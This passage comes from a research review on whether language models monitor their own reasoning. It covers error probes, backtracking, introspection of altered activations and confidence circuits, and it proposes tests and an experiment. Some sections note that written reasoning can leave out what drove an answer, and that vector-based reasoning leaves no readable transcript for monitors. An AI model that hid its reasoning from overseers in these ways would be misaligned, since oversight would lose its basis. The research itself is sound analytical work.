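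A pass can also contain information about an error without correcting it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained a probe to tell correct from incorrect reasoning from the model's activations. They generated up to 12 solutions per problem and kept the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong. This was no better than choosing at random and much worse than taking the most common answer, although at least one solution was correct for 88 to 91 percent of problems. Replacing activations in the reasoning with those from a correct solution, or blending the two, sharply reduced accuracy. The study concludes that the error signal is "diagnostic" and doesn't cause the model to reason better or worse.

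The patching result is weak evidence against a monitor, because changing a monitor's signal needn't repair the reasoning it tracks. The change should affect whether the model backtracks, which accuracy measures only indirectly. The failure to pick out good solutions is stronger evidence against one. A signal that separates right from wrong reasoning overall, but can't rank several attempts at one problem, may mostly reflect how hard the problem is.

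### The same weights for writing and judging

Generating a step and evaluating it can be separate processes even when the same weights do both, just as a person can write a draft and then reread it. Sharing weights therefore doesn't by itself rule out the loop as a meta level.

Shared weights do limit which errors the model can find. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that asking a model to revise the answers that the probe flagged lowered accuracy by 3 percent. Even asking for revisions only to wrong answers raised accuracy by just 1 percent. The researchers attribute this to the model correcting an answer with the same flawed computation that produced it. Zhang and colleagues also note that when models refine their own text repeatedly, the gains usually stop after a few rounds.

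Models recover much better from errors they didn't make. Phan and colleagues inserted arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of three distilled R1 models and Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba. On school mathematics problems, the R1 models wrote out a correction less than 6 percent of the time. Yet in 55 to 78 percent of cases, their reasoning ended with a wrong answer but their final answer was right. Qwen3 4B wrote out a correction in 43 percent of cases, and in 82 percent on a harder set of problems.

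Recovery was much rarer when the models' own reasoning had gone wrong. Phan and colleagues report a rate of no more than 1.9 percent, but that is a share of all problems, and the reasoning was correct in the great majority of them. The R1 models answered correctly on about 7 to 11 percent of the school problems where their reasoning had reached a wrong conclusion. The difference is partly because models make their own mistakes mostly on problems that are hard for them. But it also fits the effect of shared weights, since a planted mistake is more likely than the model's own to conflict with what the model would otherwise compute. Similarly, people rereading a draft find slips of the pen more easily than their own misconceptions.

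Phan and colleagues interpret correct answers after wrong reasoning as a sign of hidden error detection. But the models could have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again. To test this, the researchers hid the question in one experiment and, in another, made the answer begin with a phrase that referred back to the reasoning. The models still recovered, which makes it less likely that they started over completely. However, the reasoning often restates enough of the problem to allow a new calculation, so the experiments don't show that the models represented the planted step as a mistake.

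### A transcript that anyone could read

Any other reader of the text can get the same information from an emitted token that a forward pass gets. Monitoring through the text therefore gives the model no privileged access. The model interprets its written reasoning much as people, on Carruthers's account of self-knowledge, interpret their own behavior.

So such monitoring isn't introspection in Singh and colleagues' strong sense. It can still come from a meta level, because Nelson and Narens don't require the information to be private. A hiker who sees their own footprints ahead, realizes they have been walking in a circle and changes direction has monitored and controlled the walk, even though anyone else could have read the same footprints.

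The model's later passes can also read cached states that a different model reading the same text would not have. But the studies of backtracking don't establish that a model uses these states when it backtracks, since they don't separate the effect of the cached states from the effect of the text.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

The transcript can omit what produced the answer, and a pass that monitors only the text will then miss it. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process behind the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a known influence had affected the answers of open reasoning models. In 11.8 percent of these cases, neither the written reasoning nor the final answer acknowledged the influence.

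*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered the models' written reasoning, for example by inserting a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. In 27 percent of cases, the models corrected the error as they continued. In the rest, they either carried it through to a wrong answer or reached the right answer without mentioning it, in which case the false step evidently didn't determine the result. Liu and colleagues also report that models' confidence often hardly changes when they write reflective remarks.

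How much a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes varies with the problem. A model may settle on the capital of Australia before it writes any reasoning, so that reasoning may have no effect on the answer. But if a problem needs a longer chain of steps than the model has layers, the model can't reliably reach the answer without writing intermediate results. The text then has to carry some of the information that determines the answer, though not necessarily in a form that people would recognize. The loop is therefore a better basis for monitoring on long serial problems than on questions that one pass can answer.

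### Judging the length of its own reasoning

We might expect a system that monitors its reasoning to track how long that reasoning is. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, asked R1 to solve competition mathematics problems within budgets of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. R1 wrote about 8,000 tokens whatever the budget. Doubling the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens lengthened the reasoning by about 20 percent, and raising it from 2,000 to 32,000 added only 5 percent. The researchers conclude that R1 can't monitor the length of its reasoning.

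Their experiment tests control more than monitoring, because a model could register its length and still continue. R1's training also didn't reward its reasoning for keeping to a budget. When Marjanović and colleagues trained a small model with an extra reward for finishing within 100 tokens of the budget, the length of its reasoning followed the budget, and the model began to comment on whether it was within the limit. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, likewise used reinforcement learning to make a model keep to a requested length. The architecture therefore doesn't prevent a model from keeping to a budget.

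Models are also poor at estimating how long a task takes them. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested four families of models on 68 tasks. Before starting a task, the models overestimated its duration by a factor of 4 to 7, often predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds. Their estimates afterwards were wrong by about a factor of ten in either direction. When GPT-5 was given pairs of tasks in which the one that sounded harder was quicker, it correctly picked the longer task only 18 percent of the time, which suggests that it relied on how hard each task sounded.

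Estimating time is a partly unfair test of a meta level, because the number of seconds a pass takes depends on the hardware and appears in neither the text nor the activations. But a model could have estimated the length of its output, which would at least have helped with the comparisons. The models' estimates seem to come instead from what people write about how long tasks take people.

A more relevant failure is not knowing when to stop. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models often fail to recognize that they have reached a correct answer and keep checking or backtrack needlessly. When a question lacks a necessary premise, they may notice the gap early and then speculate at length about what the user meant. Marjanović and colleagues observed R1 expressing confidence in a claim and then re-examining it. In these cases,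 the monitoring either missed the relevant fact or had little control over what the model generated next.

However, the activations contain information about progress. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, found a signal that tracks how far a model has come in its reasoning. When they pushed this signal forward, the model sometimes reached the same answer with as little as a sixth of the tokens. Rufail, Huang and colleagues, in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, found a pattern in the activations of three model families that completes exactly one turn over a chain of reasoning.

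Such a signal could be simpler than it looks. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained probes to predict which tenth of the reasoning a token belonged to. The probes worked, though less well on long texts. According to the paper, however, the current position and a guess at the total length could be enough to make these predictions. The signal that Eisenstadt and colleagues altered may likewise represent readiness to stop rather than progress toward a solution. Still, changing it affected how long the model continued, which R1's written instructions barely did.

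### Vectors in place of words

Some experimental models feed a vector back to layer 1 instead of a token. In a design Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model uses its final vector at one position as the starting vector at the next, and returns to writing words after several such steps. Each step still adds a full stack of layers to the chain of computation. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes this as a way to increase the number of sequential steps without expressing each one in language.

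This would remove most of the bottleneck between passes. In a model of Gemma's width, the vector could carry up to 86,016 bits instead of 18. It could record that "Canberra" led "Sydney" by 51 to 49, so a monitor in the lowest layers of the next pass could respond directly to the narrow lead. The software would also not have to pick one candidate at each step, so the model could carry both forward.

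The transcript objections would be much weaker, because there would be no transcript of these steps for an outsider to read. A report on the steps would have to draw on internal states or on a new computation from the prompt. The same weights would still do both the reasoning and the evaluation, so the evaluation could still share the reasoning's errors.

A model can also change its answer while reasoning without words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which answer to a multiple-choice question was leading at each of a model's unwritten steps. It counted a change as backtracking if one answer led for at least three steps in a row and another then led for at least three and became the final answer. The model backtracked on 32 percent of questions, and its accuracy on these was 34 percent higher than on the rest. In 72 percent of the changes, the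 model abandoned the wrong option whose wording was most similar to the question, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. In 52 percent, it moved to the right answer.

The study calls this directed error correction, but it doesn't require a monitor. A process that only accumulates evidence could first favor the option that resembles the question and then move away from it as other evidence builds up, without representing the first answer as a mistake. When a model writes "that's not right", researchers at least have a place to look for such a representation, whereas a chain of vectors has no written marker to guide them.

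## Which tests would show a separate meta level

When a model drops a wrong answer, it may have detected a mistake, or it may just have gathered more evidence. The same doubt applies to any signal that looks like monitoring, because a simpler process could produce it. Six tests each exclude one such explanation:

1. Nobody can predict the signal from the input alone. If they can, the model may be judging the question rather than its own processing.
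2. Changing the signal changes what the model does. If it doesn't, the signal may be a by-product that a probe can read but the model never uses.
3. The signal contains information that the first-order signal lacks. If it doesn't, it may be a copy of whatever selected the answer.
4. Damage to the monitor spares the task, and damage to the task spares the monitor. If either fails, one computation may be producing both the answer and the rating.
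5. The same signal serves many tasks, such as rating trivia answers and checking sums. If it doesn't, the model may have learned a habit for one kind of question.
6. The signal responds to the model's own state and not to any oddity. If strange text sets it off too, it may be a general alarm.

A signal can fail some of these tests and still belong to some kind of meta level. A model that monitors its own written reasoning fails the first test, since anyone can read the text, but it may still control its search. A monitor that works only for trivia also counts. But the case that a signal is separate is weak if it only copies the answer's probability, or if no damage to the model can impair the signal or the answer alone.

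### Labels that the input gives away

In neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience, people see a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted it for language models. They showed Llama 3.1 8B a set of sentences about moral and immoral acts, each with a label of 0 or 1. The label depended on how far the model's activations for that sentence lay along a chosen direction. The model then had to label a new sentence.

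The model got better at monitoring its activations along a given direction as it saw more examples. It did best with the direction that separates moral from immoral sentences, and worse with directions that had no clear meaning, especially those that accounted for little of the variation in its activations. Li, Xiong and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their own activations.

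But the model could have succeeded by reading the sentences. If most sentences labeled 1 describe cruelty, it can label a new cruel sentence 1 without consulting its activations. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels before computing the direction. The labels the model had to predict still followed from its activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. Accuracy fell to near the majority baseline, the score for always giving the more common label. For the directions without a clear meaning, they trained probes on the sentences' input vectors, before any layer had processed them. These probes did as well as the model or better.

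The result with shuffled labels means that the original success is no evidence of monitoring. It doesn't prove that the model can't monitor its activations, because a direction computed from random labels may account for little of the variation in those activations, and Li, Xiong and colleagues had already found such directions harder to report. They also found that models can write sentences that produce a chosen label, but this is no evidence of monitoring either, because a model that writes about cruelty will have the activations typical of cruelty whether or not it monitors them.

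Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They used Patchscopes, which turns activations into descriptions, to measure how strongly a model holds a belief, such as that the capital of France is Paris. This strength is the share of activations, over all layers and positions, whose description contains the answer. If "Paris" appears in the descriptions of 30 out of 100 activations, the strength is 0.3. Singh and colleagues' probes, which were given only two names, predicted this strength at least as well as the models did.

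Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also strengthened the representation of the false answer, and the model's predictions shifted accordingly. But a model that computed its prediction from the two names would shift in the same way when one of them changed, so this result doesn't support the claim.

One design avoids the problem by having the model report something that nobody could guess. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, for example between apartments. Each person's weights for five attributes were random and never appeared in the training text. The weights the model reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices, while the guesses of a model without this training had almost none. However, training may have stored a fact about each person's preferences, which the model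 could look up later without monitoring any decision, so passing the first test isn't enough to show a separate meta level.

A model's confidence ratings may also reflect how hard a question is for models in general, rather than the state of the model that gives them. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that models largely agree about which questions they are likely to get right. But the models also tend to succeed on the same questions, so this agreement may be correct, as the study acknowledges. The informative questions are those that one model gets right and another gets wrong. On these, a model that monitors itself should be confident when it is the one that is right.

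### Effort at the first layer

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained probes for six states they consider metacognitive, including effort, perceived risk and the expertise of the audience. For each state, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair contained the same question but different instructions. For effort, one prompt told the model to answer immediately and the other to take its time and show its reasoning.

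In Qwen3 30B, which has 48 layers, a probe could tell the two kinds of prompt apart perfectly after the first layer. The model had barely begun to process the question, so there was hardly any effort to monitor. The probe was probably picking up the instruction's words, which the first layer's attention can collect. The probe for audience expertise started at 64 percent accuracy and reached 99 percent only at layer 31, but the model could also produce this rise by gradually interpreting the instruction.

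The study argues that the states are real and distinct because the probes' directions are nearly at right angles to one another, but six differently worded pairs of instructions would also produce six different directions. The average differences between the paired prompts also shared one large component. The researchers interpret it as a signal that someone had modified the prompt, but a general alarm would also respond to a modified prompt.

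Steering Qwen3 30B along the effort direction shortened its answers by 28 percent and raised its accuracy on math problems from 81 to 88 percent. Steering models along the direction for audience expertise had almost no effect, although the probe could detect it nearly perfectly. So a signal can affect behavior and still come from the prompt, and a probe can detect a signal that the model doesn't use.

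### Double dissociation

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still solve algebra problems. This single dissociation suggests that language and algebra are separate, but language might simply be harder and need more of the brain to be intact. Other people lose the ability to calculate after brain damage but still speak normally. Together, the two cases form a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty alone can't explain.

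Suppose that answering and rating both depend on one resource with a strength of 10. Answering needs a strength of at least 3, and rating needs at least 7. Damage that cuts the strength to 5 ruins the ratings and leaves the answers intact, even though one computation produces both. Damage to this resource could not ruin the answers and leave the ratings intact, because any strength too low for answering is also too low for rating.

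Correlations can't replace tests that damage part of a model. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) argues that matching language models' representations to brain activity can't show whether two stages of processing are separable. The same limit applies to studies of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between models' stated confidence and the probabilities they gave to the answer options. This suggests two signals, but a single signal could produce the same correlation if the stated confidence were a noisy reading of it.

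Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, shows what damage does when a separate part definitely exists. Phua built small agents that act in a grid world, some with a self-model, a component that receives the agent's internal state and intended action and supplies its confidence. Disabling the self-model left performance largely intact, but the agent's confidence no longer distinguished right choices from wrong ones. This is again a single dissociation, and Phua designed the agent so that its confidence would depend on the self-model. To complete the test, Phua would have to damage the part that chooses actions and check whether the self-model still detected bad choices.

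In a transformer, one half of a double dissociation, an impaired rating with an intact answer, can appear even if a single computation produces both the rating and the answer. This is because once the model has written an answer such as "Canberra", damage at later positions can't change it. A fair test has to apply the same damage while the model is choosing its answer.

Tests that damage the model's ability to answer can also mislead, because the damage may produce sillier errors, which Gemma detects more easily. Researchers could check for this by having an undamaged copy of the model rate the same answers. If the damaged model separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as the copy does, the damage left its monitor intact.

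Damage can also affect more than the ability it targets. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) removed a core set of parameters and made the models far worse at predicting text, so any other effect might have reflected this general decline. The study recommends varying the amount of damage and comparing it with damage elsewhere that harms text prediction equally. If two kinds of damage raise perplexity by the same amount but only one ruins the confidence ratings, general decline can't explain the difference.

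### Copies, chains and shared features

Ablation can also miss a monitor that exists. Removing one component may change little, because others sometimes compensate (the Hydra effect) or already hold a copy of its signal, as the last token of Gemma's answer seems to do.

Components in a chain show the opposite pattern. If three components pass a signal along and each is essential, removing any one stops the signal, so their separate effects add up to three times the effect of removing all three at once.

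Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Wired for Overconfidence*, when they looked for the components that make small models overconfident. In Qwen2.5 3B, the effects of ablating ten components separately added up to 20.3 on the study's scale, but ablating all ten together had an effect of only 8.5. The components' functions therefore overlap, and no single ablation measures how much one component contributes by itself.

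Removing a feature that has several uses could harm both a task and its monitor, which would make two processes look like one. For example, the gates in Gemma's circuit for injected thoughts also respond to ordinary text that leads up to a "no". A more precise test would remove only the direction in the feature's output that carries the monitoring signal.

### A separate circuit that doesn't track correctness

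Zhao and colleagues studied questions that the models answered wrongly but confidently. They replaced the wrong answer in the text with the right one and kept the cases in which this sharply lowered the model's confidence. Then they traced which connections carried the change. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6 percent of the total, reduced the models' preference for high confidence ratings by 74 to 79 percent.

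This circuit has much of what we would expect of a separate meta level. In Qwen2.5 3B, where the researchers compared the two circuits, it shares only three of its ten most important components with the circuit that retrieves the answer. Eight of the ten recur across three sets of questions, so the circuit isn't specific to one task.

But the circuit hardly responds to whether the answer is right. In one example, the model had said that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect. When the researchers replaced wrong answers like this one, confidence fell on average by 8.5 for the right answer, by 7.7 for a plausible wrong one such as "priest", and by 8.7 for an unrelated phrase such as "board game". They conclude that the model is confident in what it said, whether or not it is true.

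Zhao and colleagues selected answers with unusually high confidence, so almost any replacement would tend to get a lower rating. The result could also mean that the circuit monitors the model's own search by comparing the written answer with a trace of it, but the choice of cases is a simpler explanation. Having mostly separate parts therefore doesn't make this circuit a monitor.

Steering the circuit reduced the average gap between Qwen's stated confidence and its accuracy from 49 to 11 percentage points on one set of questions. This is useful, but it isn't evidence of monitoring either, because a model could eliminate the gap by giving every answer the same rating, equal to its average accuracy, without being able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

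### Information that doesn't reach the report

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, could report a change to their own computation. Ferrara altered the models' activations while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. The study compared these trials with sham trials, which altered nothing, and with random disturbances. It also gave the visible text to an unaltered copy of the model to measure how much an outside reader could infer from it.

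The reports were no better than guessing. Over 11,216 pairs of real and sham trials in two of the models, they scored 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Ferrara also showed that any advantage over chance was smaller than 0.15 percentage points, which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference.

Linear probes at the altered layer, however, detected the change with 96 and 75 percent accuracy in the two models, and probes at later layers made no errors. Ferrara also trained a version of Qwen2.5 7B to report such changes. It detected all 100 changes in a test with new directions and raised no false alarms in 100 sham trials, so the method can register correct reports. The ordinary version almost always answered that nothing had changed, but it was less confident in that answer after a real change, with a score of 0.647. The drop in confidence may have been a specific response to the change,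 or the change may have disrupted the model's output more generally.

These results don't contradict the evidence from Gemma 3 27B, which is larger than any model in Ferrara's study. Ferrara also required the models to reply in a fixed format, which may have affected the results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that a rigid format suppressed Gemma's detection of injected thoughts but not that of the much larger Qwen3 235B. Ferrara's study is better evidence about what small models report when asked than about what any model could do.

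Two controls are useful in experiments that alter a model's activations and then ask whether it detects the change. An altered activation can push the model toward "yes" directly, without any process that reads the alteration, which Ferrara calls leakage. Researchers can limit leakage by making changes so small that they hardly affect the model's output. The alteration can also change how the model interprets the question, which researchers can prevent by ending the intervention before the question begins.

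### A decisive experiment

An experiment that combines these controls could use Gemma 3 27B, because researchers have already located its stored evaluation. It would start with a few thousand trivia questions that Gemma answers correctly by a wide margin. Each answer would be a single token, so that Gemma makes only one choice per answer. Here, "Canberra" stands for such an answer and "Sydney" for a tempting wrong one.

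The experimenters change the activations only at the last position before the answer, where the model makes its choice. The software then writes the answer, and every later position runs normally, so later positions can learn about the change only from the cache. Gemma rates the answer from 0 to 9 and decides whether to keep or withdraw it. There are four kinds of trial:

- In a near tie, the intervention strengthens "Sydney" until it almost equals "Canberra", but the software still writes "Canberra".
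- In an equal disturbance, the intervention changes the probabilities by the same total amount but favors other ways to begin the reply, such as "The". "Canberra" keeps its lead over "Sydney", and the software writes "Canberra".
- In a forced error, the intervention makes "Sydney" the favorite by a wide margin, and the software writes "Sydney".
- In a sham trial, nothing changes, and the software writes "Canberra".

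The text is identical in the sham, near-tie and equal-disturbance trials, so nobody could tell them apart from the text alone. The possible sources of the rating predict different results:

| Source of the rating | Near tie, compared with sham | Equal disturbance, compared with sham | Forced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the written answer | No change | No change | Low rating |
| A general alarm | Lower | Lower | Low rating |
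| The lead of the chosen answer | Lower | No change | High rating |
| A separate monitor of the search | Lower | No change | Low rating |

The equal disturbance needs careful adjustment. Ferrara tried to match random disturbances to the real ones by their effect on the output, and came within about 1 percent in one model but overshot by 40 percent in another. A near tie also leaves a trace of "Sydney" in the cache, which might lower the rating just by being there. To check for this, the experimenters could add the same trace at an earlier position that plays no part in the choice, where a monitor of the search shouldn't respond to it.

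If the results match the last row, Gemma's rating uses both the state of its search and other evidence about the answer. The next stage would test whether this evaluation is separable. The experimenters would use half of the questions to find the directions at later positions that distinguish near ties from sham trials. They would then remove these directions at every position, including the one where Gemma chooses its answer, and test Gemma on new questions that it sometimes gets wrong. In a second condition, they would keep the directions and damage the components that retrieve facts until accuracy falls from perhaps 80 to 50 percent.

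If there is a separate meta level, removing the directions should make the ratings worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, without lowering accuracy. Gemma should also stop withdrawing answers after near ties. After damage to retrieval, its ratings should still identify the wrong answers. If a single computation both finds and evaluates answers, removing the directions should also lower accuracy, or damaging retrieval should make the ratings uninformative. Uninformative ratings would be less decisive evidence, because a separate evaluation might need the same stored facts as the search.

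The experimenters should compare both kinds of damage with damage elsewhere that raises perplexity by the same amount. They should also remove all suspected copies of the signal at the same time, and repeat the test on arithmetic using the directions they found on trivia.

For Gemma, the most likely outcome is the first row of the table, since interventions just before the answer had no effect on its confidence ratings in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*. The result could differ in a larger model, or in one trained to say when it doesn't know.

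### How the candidates score

The table below applies the six tests to the mechanisms that come closest to a meta level. "Untested" includes cases with only partial evidence, such as a single dissociation.

Some entries need qualification. The gate circuit fails the last test because Gemma's reports confuse injections with unusual prompts, but nobody measured the gates themselves in that experiment. The "can't answer" circuit also fails the last test, because a familiar name can switch it off when the model has no answer. The post-answer evaluation fails it because it seems to judge the written answer regardless of who wrote it. The workspace passes two tests for content about the world but not for content about the model itself. Backtracking fails the first test to the extent that it relies on the written text, and whether it also uses cached states is unknown.

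| Test | Gate circuit | "Can't answer" circuit | Post-answer evaluation | Mid-layer workspace | Written backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input alone can't predict it | Passed | Untested | Untested | Untested | Failed |
| Changing it changes the output | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Adds to the first-order signal | Untested | Untested | Passed | Untested | Untested |
| Double dissociation from the task | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
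| Serves many tasks | Untested | Untested | Passed | Passed | Untested |
| Responds to the model's own state, not to any oddity | Failed | Failed | Failed | Untested | Untested |
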